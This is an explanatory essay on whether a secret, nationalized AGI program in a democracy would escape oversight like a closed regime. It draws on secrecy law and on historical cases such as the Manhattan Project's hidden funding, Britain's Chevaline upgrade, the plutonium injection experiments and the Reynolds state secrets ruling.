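# Would a Nationalized AI Project in a Democracy Behave Like a Closed Regime?

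## What it means for a democratic program to behave like a closed regime

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the effort to build it. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some people want a democratic government to take over this work, often because they think a technology with such large military uses should not belong to private firms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports that the US National Security Agency has already used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

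A government project built around such systems would probably be at least partly secret. This raises the question, which predates AI, of whether a democracy's secret program differs from a dictatorship's in any way that matters to the people it could harm.

### The forms nationalization can take

Nationalization here means that the state takes ownership, or decisive control, of the development of the most capable AI. Most people picture ownership. The US government already holds roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI's chief executive has discussed a government stake in the company with President Trump, CTV News reported. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the state should go much further. Others apparently agree. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned fellow executives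 in June 2026 that supporters of nationalization had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026). A small stake does not count as nationalization here. The stake discussed for OpenAI was 5 percent, and a shareholder of that size cannot decide what a company trains or releases.

A government can also gain control by contract. Anthropic put its model Claude into classified government systems but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. If Anthropic had depended on the Pentagon for most of its income, the Pentagon could have dictated terms without owning any of the company.

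The third route is control over release, which the US government tried in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export rules to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on June 26 that the government had then allowed some US companies access to Mythos. Four days later, the government lifted the restrictions, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

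Soft nationalization is growing state control over companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States government will first demand reports from AI companies, then set conditions on training and release, and then draw the companies into classified work. The government would seize the companies outright only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

### How classification works

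A classified program is government work whose content only certain people may lawfully know. The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. Officials may classify information only if they can describe how its disclosure would damage national security. The order sets three levels according to the severity of that damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

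To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Because of the last condition, even a general with a Top Secret clearance has no right to open a Top Secret file unless the job requires it.

When the ordinary rules for a classification level seem too weak, a few senior officials may create a special access program, with a shorter list of people and stricter handling. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes a parallel system run by intelligence agencies. Each program can contain compartments, and those can contain sub-compartments, so colleagues in the same building may not know what the others do. Some programs are "unacknowledged", which means that only people with access know they exist. If a citizen asks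 for records about one, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that any exist.

The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and people with access may challenge a classification they think improper. But people without access cannot challenge a document they have never heard of. Even the government's monitor of the system, the Information Security Oversight Office, may be allowed to send only its director into the most sensitive programs.

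Since 2022, Congress has required intelligence agencies to notify it before they create a controlled access program. Presidents have not always accepted such requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022), President Trump objected in 2017 to a provision that required 30 days' notice before a new special access program, in nearly the same words President George W. Bush had used against similar provisions.

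The order lets the government classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. This mostly excludes research that an AI company does with its own money for its own customers. The government could classify that research if it took over the company or gave it a large enough defense contract.

### Who owns it, and who can stop it

Ownership does not determine whether a project is secret. History has examples of both open and secret projects under state and private ownership, though people often assume that a state project must be secret and a private one open.

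| | Outsiders could see the program and stop it | Outsiders could hardly see it or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state ran it** | Apollo, the US Moon program (1961–1972) | The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb (1942–1946) |
| **A private company ran it** | The Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania | Lockheed's development of the F-117 stealth aircraft |

Apollo was competing with a strong military rival and spending enormous sums of public money, yet Congress debated its budget in public and reporters watched its launches. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, congressional committees held hearings within months. Senator Walter Mondale used one of them to force the disclosure of an internal review that had faulted the main contractor. No American crew flew again until October 1968. The review came out because a senator could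 ask about a document and get an answer, even though Apollo's managers had not been especially candid.

Private ownership guarantees neither public scrutiny nor secrecy. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear plant, a presidential commission took evidence in public, and the federal regulator kept the undamaged reactor shut until 1985. Lockheed was also a private company, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge its stealth aircraft until 1988, seven years after the first flight.

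State ownership does not determine whether an AGI project would resemble Apollo or the Manhattan Project. A company could also move from the left column to the right through classified contracts without any change in its shareholders. The Cairo Review reaches a similar view about the 2026 disputes, that who holds authority over a model matters more than who owns the firm.

### A test with four features

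A closed regime is a government that no outside body can force to disclose, to stop or to answer for what it did. "Outside" means independent of the officials who run the program in question. A legislature, a court and the press can each qualify. A program inside a democracy behaves like part of a closed regime to the extent that it has these features:

1. The people it harms do not know of the harm, or do not know its cause.
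2. No outsider can compel the program to disclose what it does.
3. No outsider can order it to halt.
4. No reckoning comes later, whether through a trial, an inquiry, compensation or an election.

One Soviet case had all four. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. No Soviet court or newspaper could force them to admit the leak, and no legislature could close the facility. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military origin in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

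When applying the test, a power on paper should count only if its holder knows enough to use it. If a court could stop an experiment, but nobody who knows about the experiment can reach the court, the program still has the third feature. An observer can check the first three features on any given day, but for the fourth has to wait to see whether a reckoning comes. A program may therefore look fully closed for decades and then turn out not to have been.

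### Deep and shallow secrets

The first two features depend on how much outsiders know. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen develops a way to grade this, starting from a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private dealings. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret, and she can try to find out more. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she doesn't know there is anything to look into.

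Some officials know a government secret, others suspect it, and most citizens do neither. Pozen therefore treats depth as a scale with four measures: how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. A state secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about the matter, check it or influence it. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and have some idea what it is.

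The "sorts of people" measure is the least obvious. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is safest while only intelligence officers know it, since they share training, goals and a habit of silence. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, learn of the plot, they may object or take their objections higher. Deep secrets are also hard to keep in Congress, because rival parties each have an interest in exposing the other. As for time, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public learned of it the day after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

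Whether a secret counts as deep also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, everyone assumed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was developing nuclear ones. Human radiation experiments were even further from what the public expected. The general rules of military secrecy were public, but they gave Americans no effective warning that officials might conduct such experiments.

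A national AGI project would probably have both shallow and deep secrets. The project as a whole would be hard to hide because so many people already follow the companies, their staff and their data centers. But a dangerous test result, or a decision to turn a model on the country's own citizens, could remain a deep secret. Washington already has a shallow AI secret. The administration reportedly finalized a framework for the most capable models in August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics can demand the framework because they know it exists.

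Shallow secrets can still do harm. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that some conceal illegal conduct, which a focus on depth can miss. Pozen himself notes that dictatorships often like open secrets. Under Stalin, everyone knew that certain acts could lead to a labor camp, although no published list named them, and this knowledge helped frighten people into obedience. Knowing about a program helps citizens only if someone can act on that knowledge, so the test covers the power to halt a program as well as the power to see it.

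### Delegated power and guardianship

Officials might defend this arrangement by arguing that AGI is too complex and too dangerous for public control. The political scientist Robert Dahl challenged that argument in the nuclear age. He called the underlying idea guardianship, meaning rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue, as in Plato's *Republic*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) chose nuclear weapons as the strongest case for guardianship because few decisions are as technical and none has larger consequences.

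Dahl still rejected the case for leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts. These decisions involve moral judgments, such as which targets are permissible and when surrender would be better than war, and weapons experts have no special competence in those. Their technical record did not inspire confidence either. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the North American air defense warning center lacked a dependable emergency power supply. Dahl added that planners' errors tend to stay hidden from the public, perhaps until it is too late to correct them.

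Dahl's distinction between delegating power and giving it up is the most useful here. Citizens of a democracy lend authority to officials and can take it back, whereas under guardianship they give it up permanently and can recover it only by revolution. Dahl places American nuclear officials on the democratic side, though without much enthusiasm, because they are formally, and to some extent actually, under political control. He was more pessimistic in 1953, when he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

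While a deep secret holds, delegation and guardianship look the same from outside, because citizens cannot recall a power if they do not know that anyone is using it.

### Two arguments about what secrecy does

Those who think regime type stops mattering inside a secret program can reason as follows:

1. Officials in a democracy behave better than officials in a dictatorship mainly because outsiders can discover, stop and punish what they do.
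2. Outsiders can act only on what they know about.
3. Classification lets the executive decide which outsiders know.
4. So inside a classified program the outside restraints fall away, and officials there face much the same temptations as their counterparts in a dictatorship.

Nuclear policy gives this argument its best support. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren examines secrecy, the concentration of power in executives, and the obstacles to agreeing on strategy in advance. The paper concludes that some ideas about nuclear strategy fit democracy better than others, but none fits well enough.

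The first premise is the weakest. Dahl gives officials' upbringing in a democratic culture as one reason to trust delegated power more than guardianship, and officials don't lose that upbringing when they work in secret. Pozen's Justice Department lawyers are also a restraint, and they work inside the executive. How well such internal restraints hold when no one is watching is an empirical question.

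The opposing argument looks at everything around the program:

1. A secret program in a democracy draws its money, staff and legal authority from a society whose elections, courts and press still work.
2. Through those contacts, information escapes, and the government cannot wholly prevent it.
3. Once outsiders know, they have the power to compel disclosure, order a halt and punish.
4. So they reach the program in the end, and officials who expect this behave better from the start.

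Sagar (2013) supports the second premise in a reply to a later article by Pozen on why American governments punish so few leakers. Sagar argues that the executive has been both unable and unwilling to stop leaks, because law and technology limit what it can do and elected leaders have to respect strong public feelings.

This argument is weakest where it says "in the end", because an official who expects exposure in thirty years, after retirement and perhaps after death, has little reason to change course now. The two arguments could also both be right about the same program, since one describes it while the secret is kept and the other describes what happens once the secret comes out. How long the secret lasts then determines which argument matters more and how much of the damage can still be undone.

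### Two identical laboratories

Suppose two secret state laboratories, one in a democracy and one in a dictatorship, have the same buildings, the same computers and equally able staff. On the first day, each director orders the staff to copy the private messages of a million citizens and train an AI system on them.

On that day, the million people in each country cannot object because they do not know. But the staff have different options. An engineer in the democratic laboratory who thinks the secrecy hides a crime can challenge the classification under rules that forbid retaliation against her, though she may not trust those rules. Her counterpart in the dictatorship has no such rules.

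After a year, the democratic laboratory has gone through a budget cycle, and a department head has had to review its special access status. Congress may have received a notice with the program's name in it. Some employees have left, bound by their nondisclosure agreements but free to talk to a lawyer. Any of these events could expose the secret, but none is certain to. The department head belongs to the same executive that approved the work, and the notice to Congress could list the program without mentioning anybody's messages. Both laboratories most likely still have the first three features of a closed regime. If an engineer at the democratic laboratory does talk, though, a newspaper can print the story and a judge can hear it.

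After twenty years, the difference is large. The democracy has normally had at least three heads of government, some of them probably from a party with no wish to protect the one that began the program. American rules declassify documents after 10 years by default and allow up to 25 for sensitive material, with exceptions beyond that, so some of the program's records may be public while others are still lawfully secret. Survivors can sue, and a committee can call the retired director to testify. In the dictatorship, the same party may still control the archive, and a reckoning may have to wait until the regime falls, as it did for Sverdlovsk.

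For the million citizens of the democracy, that could mean an explanation, an apology and perhaps some money, but it would not return their messages. By then, the system trained on those messages would have been in use for two decades, and copies of it might be running where no court could order their deletion.

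## Whether legislatures can oversee secret programs

Lawmakers can fund a secret program without knowing it, even though their control of spending should make them better placed than any court or newspaper to find and end one. The US Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out anything Congress has not appropriated by law, and a British government needs the House of Commons to approve its spending, but neither rule requires lawmakers to know what the money is for. Both countries built nuclear weapons with money their legislatures had formally approved, although few legislators knew how much of it went to those weapons.

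### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

At first, the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for other purposes. Some came from the Army Corps of Engineers, and some from "Expediting Production", an account meant to speed up arms manufacturing. By 1944, officials feared that Germany might be ahead and decided that diverted money was no longer enough. They wanted Congress to appropriate $800 million without knowing that it was for the bomb.

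In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, explained how officials hid the project's funding from most of Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who organized the government's wartime science, met a few leaders of each chamber and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions about it. The money went into the military spending bill under "Expediting Production", with a bland explanation about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who asked about it. Of the 531 members of Congress, seven or eight knew what they were voting for.

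Even those few were poorly placed to judge the project. House Speaker Sam Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Senator Elmer Thomas had never come across the word "fission". One senator got a phone call an hour beforehand and was told not to tell his staff where he was going. The leaders could decide whether they trusted Stimson, but they had nobody to ask whether the bomb was likely to work or what would follow if it did.

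Other members noticed that a large project was under way. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. The committee decided to visit the project's site at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused to allow it. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Truman got a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945.

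In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated February 25, Under Secretary Robert Patterson told Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the size and cost of the Manhattan Project. The project then employed about 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion of an eventual total of roughly $2 billion. Members of Congress had heard about it from their constituents, along with rumors of waste and expensive housing, but could learn nothing official about its nature.

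In a closed session two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked a House appropriations subcommittee for permission to move more money into Expediting Production. He told the members that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it and that it mattered greatly to winning the war. When they asked about spending, he gave them the $1.2 billion figure. He declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

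Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to satisfy. He often inspected military sites on his own initiative and at his own expense. A year earlier he had insisted on visiting the project, and Patterson had talked him out of it. On February 24, Patterson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, went to see Engel and two colleagues. Engel said he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson answered that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He also scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

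Engel had some leverage because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two discreet senators and two discreet representatives to tour the main sites. Engel eventually got his visit to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, though Edmondson thinks that Roosevelt died before it took place and that Truman had to approve it. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson advises treating Groves's recollections with caution.

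The project was a shallow secret to Engel, who knew it existed but not what it was for. He kept pressing the officials until they made small concessions. But he asked about waste, because an outsider could suspect that. He could not ask whether the United States should build an atomic bomb, or who would decide to use it, because he did not know about the bomb.

The officials had a reasonable defense. The country was at war, they feared a German bomb, and elected leaders of Congress had agreed to the secrecy. But that agreement is weak evidence of legislative control, because the officials chose which leaders to tell and told them two years after Roosevelt had approved the work. A leader who disagreed could hardly have persuaded colleagues to refuse the money, because the reason for refusing it was secret.

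### Chevaline and the British Parliament

British governments of both main parties also hid nuclear spending in peacetime. In October 1946, Hugh Dalton, the finance minister in Clement Attlee's Labour government, argued that the country could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. The following January, Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on a British bomb at a meeting without Dalton. In 1948 the government told Parliament that atomic weapons were under development and that saying more would not be in the public interest. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was briefed on how Attlee's governments had concealed the cost from Parliament, according to a British Academy chronology.

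Chevaline, a later and longer case, was an upgrade to Polaris, the nuclear missile that British submarines carried. It added decoys and other devices to help the warheads get through the missile defenses that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Official studies of such an upgrade began in 1967. In October 1973, Conservative Prime Minister Edward Heath and three other ministers approved Chevaline's development.

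Labour won the next two elections. Its manifesto for the second, in October 1974, renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. In November, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told his full Cabinet that the planned improvements to Polaris were "relatively cheap" and did not amount to a new generation of missiles. By 1977 the cost estimate had reached £810 million, and Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, decided with a small group of ministers to continue. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003) describes how four governments kept the project secret, even from many members of their Cabinets.

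Parliament learned of Chevaline on January 24, 1980, when Defence Secretary Francis Pym announced it in what he called the first Commons debate on nuclear defence for 15 years. He put the cost at about £1,000 million (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1980). A week later, an MP asked how much the government had spent in each year. Pym refused to say in a written answer, also printed in Hansard, saying the figures would reveal the project's timetable. In May, a minister told the House of Lords which heading in the published budget had carried the money, but again withheld the yearly figures. Another minister could not tell the Lords when the government had first informed Parliament of the project (Hansard, 1982).

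The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who check how the government spends money, then examined the project and issued a critical report in its 1981–82 session. Its chairman, Robert Sheldon, later summarized the case in a Commons speech (Hansard, 1984). In 1972 the government expected to spend £175 million, but it spent three times that, £530 million at 1972 prices, and the system was five years late. Sheldon called it unacceptable to spend such sums without accounting to Parliament.

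By that time, the committee could do nothing about Chevaline itself. Spending had passed its peak when Pym made his announcement, and the Navy had the system in service by summer 1982. The committee also examined only financial management, not whether Britain had needed the upgrade. Parliament had no chance to debate that question before the government spent the money.

Chevaline did lead to better rules. The Ministry of Defence began sending the committee yearly reports on its major projects, and in 1982 it agreed to report secret projects costing more than £250 million, according to UK Parliament. But ministers could leave out the most sensitive projects. They would instead inform the National Audit Office, whose head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, would decide when to tell the committee's chairman, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Major projects expenditure*. A memorandum attached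 to the Chevaline report had already warned that the government might sometimes withhold information from the committee itself.

In January 1987, the journalist Duncan Campbell alleged that the government had broken the new rules by hiding about £500 million of spending on Zircon, a planned spy satellite. The committee's chairman and the auditor both denied it. An MP raised the dispute in the Commons but could not settle it, and asked the Speaker to make sure that the ministry was telling the auditor the truth (Hansard, 1987). Oversight was still better than in the 1970s, because an auditor who answered to Parliament now had a legal right to see the papers.

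In April 2024 the committee called for a new select committee to examine secret spending that the existing intelligence committee does not cover, including spending on nuclear weapons and special forces, according to Wired-Gov's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024). The same committee later complained that Parliament still could not properly scrutinize the defence ministry's nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion in 2024–25, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

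### A committee that knew almost everything

The United States once had a legislative committee with nearly everything that Engel and the British MPs lacked. In 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's work. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before they were final. In 1954, Congress extended this requirement to the Defense Department's nuclear work.

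The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes other advantages the joint committee had. It employed about 20 people when the law allowed most committees four professional and six clerical staff. All nuclear legislation went through it. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait, so that the committee could block them. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without finding out how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He learned both after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

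The committee was also willing to fight for information. In the 1950s the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information about some of his dealings with President Eisenhower, and Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter campaign against him. Strauss declined a further term in 1958. The committee agreed to confirm his successor only after the nominee accepted, in hearings, its view of how the Commission should operate.

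The committee used most of this power to expand the nuclear program. A 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, on which the Congressional Research Service draws heavily, found that the committee generally pushed a cautious Commission to do more. It defended the Commission's budget against House appropriators and started projects that the executive opposed. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Green and Rosenthal thought that the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy if Congress had used ordinary committees.

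This was largely because most of the joint committee's members favored nuclear power and saw its development as their mission. Only the committee had access to the secret material, so other members of Congress had little basis for disagreeing with it and almost always followed it when it was united. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. The committee was only partly an outside check, because it helped run the program it oversaw.

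Although the committee wanted more nuclear weapons, its access led to at least one important safety measure. In December 1960, members toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a lone American soldier. They took their concerns to President Kennedy early in 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The members could find the problem without a newspaper exposing it first because they were allowed onto the bases and took technical advisers with them.

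Pressure to slow the nuclear program came mostly from outside the joint congressional committee that oversaw it. In the 1970s, outside groups objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress replaced the Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. Critics had focused largely on the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and on civilian reactors and their waste, which the public could see and argue about.

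Part of the old duty to inform Congress survives in the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, which requires the secretary of energy to keep the relevant committees of each chamber "fully and currently informed" of the department's activities. Read literally, this would cover an AGI project in one of the department's national laboratories. But Congress could not restore all of the joint committee's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the kind of veto the committee held over executive decisions is unconstitutional.

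### What officials must tell Congress now

Two American laws set out how few members of Congress an administration may tell about its most sensitive programs. The first, 50 U.S.C. 3093, governs covert action, which means an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. It works as follows:

1. The president approves the action in a written "finding" that it supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow within 48 hours.
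2. The president normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins.
3. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.
4. The other committee members then receive only a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or explain why it is still essential not to.
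5. If the president gives no notice in advance, the committees must hear "in a timely fashion", with a reason for the delay.

Congress added the 180-day rule in 2010. The White House budget office had opposed proposals to change the notification rules, and a veto was possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2010).

These rules would cover an intelligence agency's secret use of an AI system to sway a foreign election, but not the building of that system, since developing a technology is not covert action.

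A secret AGI project inside the Pentagon would more likely be a special access program under the second law, 10 U.S.C. 119. The Pentagon must report on these programs to the congressional defense committees each year, briefly describing each one and giving its major milestones and cost. It must also notify the committees 30 days before starting a new program. The secretary of defense can waive parts of the reports, case by case, if including the information would harm national security. The withheld information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, perhaps a dozen people in all. Insiders call programs handled this way "waived" programs.

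The rules are better than the 1944 arrangements because the law now requires officials to notify lawmakers, including members of the minority party. In the most restricted cases, though, about the same number of lawmakers know as in 1944. Neither law lets them forbid a program, so they can only try to stop it by other means. Their ability to do that depends largely on what they may do with the information.

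Legislators briefed on a secret program can question officials in private and object to the president. They can also try to cut its funding, but they need the votes of colleagues who may know nothing about the program. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance program. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could neither fully evaluate nor endorse the program because he was not free to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the program continued.

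Rockefeller had more success opposing a program that his whole committee knew about. In December 2004, he told the Senate that he objected to an expensive secret purchase that he considered wasteful and dangerous, without saying what it was. Reporters soon identified it as a stealth spy satellite. The committee had already voted twice to end the program, but other lawmakers had kept funding it. The government reportedly canceled it in 2007.

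Members of Congress have a few lawful ways to make secrets public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say on the floor or in committee, so a member could read a secret aloud there, though colleagues could punish or even expel that member. Each intelligence committee can also vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee first used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and the president did not object.

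Most members who know a secret are unlikely to use any of these powers. Edmondson told Statecraft that senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet and already hawkish. Some do complain in public. In 2020, Senator Mike Lee walked out of a briefing on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and told reporters how little officials had been willing to answer, but the strike was already public knowledge.

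Congress can also investigate years later, as the Church Committee did with the intelligence agencies in 1975 and the Senate did with CIA interrogation.

### Whether an AGI project would be too large to hide

A legislature would probably notice an AGI project, but Congress also noticed the Manhattan Project without knowing that it was building a bomb. Patterson thought that a workforce of 120,000 was bound to make members talk. They knew that the project existed and roughly where it was, and a subcommittee knew what it had cost.

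Chevaline's funding was also included in a published budget, under a heading too broad to reveal it. The journalist Tim Weiner argues that the 1944 "Expediting Production" money began the American "black budget", meaning secret spending that Congress approves under vague headings or none. The practice grew during the Cold War to cover many programs.

Unlike Engel, lawmakers overseeing an AGI project would know roughly what it was building, so they could ask about its dangers as well as its housing costs. But officials could keep test results secret even if the data centers were in plain view. They could also put an existing model to a new use without building anything or asking Congress for more money.

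Size does give a legislature leverage, because officials running a project that costs tens of billions of dollars have to keep asking for money. Members could refuse the next payment until officials answered their questions, but only if they were willing to delay a project that officials described as vital to staying ahead of China. The subcommittee that questioned Patterson in February 1945 could have made its approval depend on his answers, but he had told it that the project was vital to winning the war, and it approved the money.

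## Whether courts can reach secret programs

One injured person can sue a government without majority support, and a judge can order officials to produce documents or stop an activity, whereas Congressman Engel could only threaten an investigation. But a judge can act only after someone sues, and that person has to know about the harm, get honest evidence of it and find a law that allows the claim. Plaintiffs suing over American military and nuclear programs have failed at each of these points.

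### Patients who did not know they had a claim

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, and then for the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. The project's workers handled plutonium, and the medical staff wanted to learn how fast the body excretes it so that they could estimate a worker's exposure from a urine sample. Nobody expected the injections to help the patients. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized at Oak Ridge with broken bones after a car crash.

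In December 1946, shortly before the Commission took over, a Manhattan Project medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He thought the secrecy rules allowed its release. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton set up in 1994, explains why the Commission disagreed. In February 1947 a declassification officer called the report dangerous because it described experiments on people, gave the locations and results, and did not mention consent. The officer wrote that without the right legal documents, the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit". The head of the Commission's Medical Division agreed with the public relations staff that publishing would be unwise.

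The fear of a lawsuit was realistic. For most of its history, the US government could not be sued for negligence, but in August 1946 Congress allowed such suits by passing the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act applied to claims dating back to January 1945, so it might have covered all 18 injections. The Commission had no written proof that the patients in the report had consented, although one of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that patients there had given some form of oral consent.

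Others in the government kept asking the Commission to release the reports. In July 1947, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing them. The Commission still refused, because the experiments had used human subjects for purposes other than treatment. That year its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters with rules for future research. Doctors had to expect some benefit to the patient and, under the second letter, get "informed consent in writing". The Commission would declassify old experiments only if they had met these conditions, so it had more reason to keep an experiment secret the worse researchers had treated the subject.

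Officials use the same classification stamps for secrets that protect the country and secrets that protect themselves. They hide a weapon design from an enemy, so a judge could read it without harming the country, and the design usually matters less as the years pass. But if they hide an experiment to avoid a lawsuit, they are hiding it from the patient and the judge, and their reason lasts as long as anyone could still sue or cause a scandal. A document can also move from one category to the other. The existence of plutonium was itself a military secret in 1945, but by 1947 the government's own reviewers saw no security reason to withhold the patient reports.

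Presidential orders have limited classification to national security since 1951, but the main plutonium report stayed classified until 1971. Doctors wrote the report in 1950, and it shaped safety rules for plutonium workers. In 1971 the Commission downgraded it to "Official Use Only", which meant officials could release it to someone who knew to ask. In 1973 researchers brought some surviving patients back for tests without telling them about the injections. A congressional report described the experiments in 1986 but attracted little notice.

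In November 1993, the *Albuquerque Tribune* published a series by Eileen Welsome that identified five of the patients, whom government papers listed only by codes such as CAL-1. The advisory committee, ACHRE, began work within months and reported in October 1995. It found that Commission officials had privately cited publicity and legal liability as reasons for secrecy while publicly saying that only national security could justify it. It also found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government had classified the existence of human radiation research. In 1996, after all 18 plutonium patients had died, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium.

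The delay did not automatically bar the families' claims. Someone suing under the 1946 act has two years to file a claim, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that this period starts only when the person knows of the injury and its cause. Still, after almost fifty years most of the doctors could no longer testify, and no court could help the patients themselves.

### Evidence the government may withhold

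In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows knew from the start that they had a claim. They sued under the Tort Claims Act and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force refused to release the report, saying that doing so would endanger national security, and offered the surviving crew as witnesses instead. The trial judge wanted to read the report privately to check this claim. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but in March 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. It held that the government had a valid privilege to withhold the report, and that Congress had never agreed that the government would pay damages just because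 officials claimed such a privilege.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is the basis of the modern state secrets privilege, which works as follows:

1. The head of a department formally claims the privilege after personally considering the matter.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press the government to justify the claim.
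4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.

A judge can go through all of these steps without reading the document, and the justices did so in *Reynolds*. The Court reasoned that the widows' need for the report was weak because they could question the crew. The widows later settled for $170,000.

The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher thinks the Court had at least two better options, according to *In the Name of National Security*, a notice of his book from the Federation of American Scientists. The Court could have let the widows keep their award or had a judge examine the report in private.

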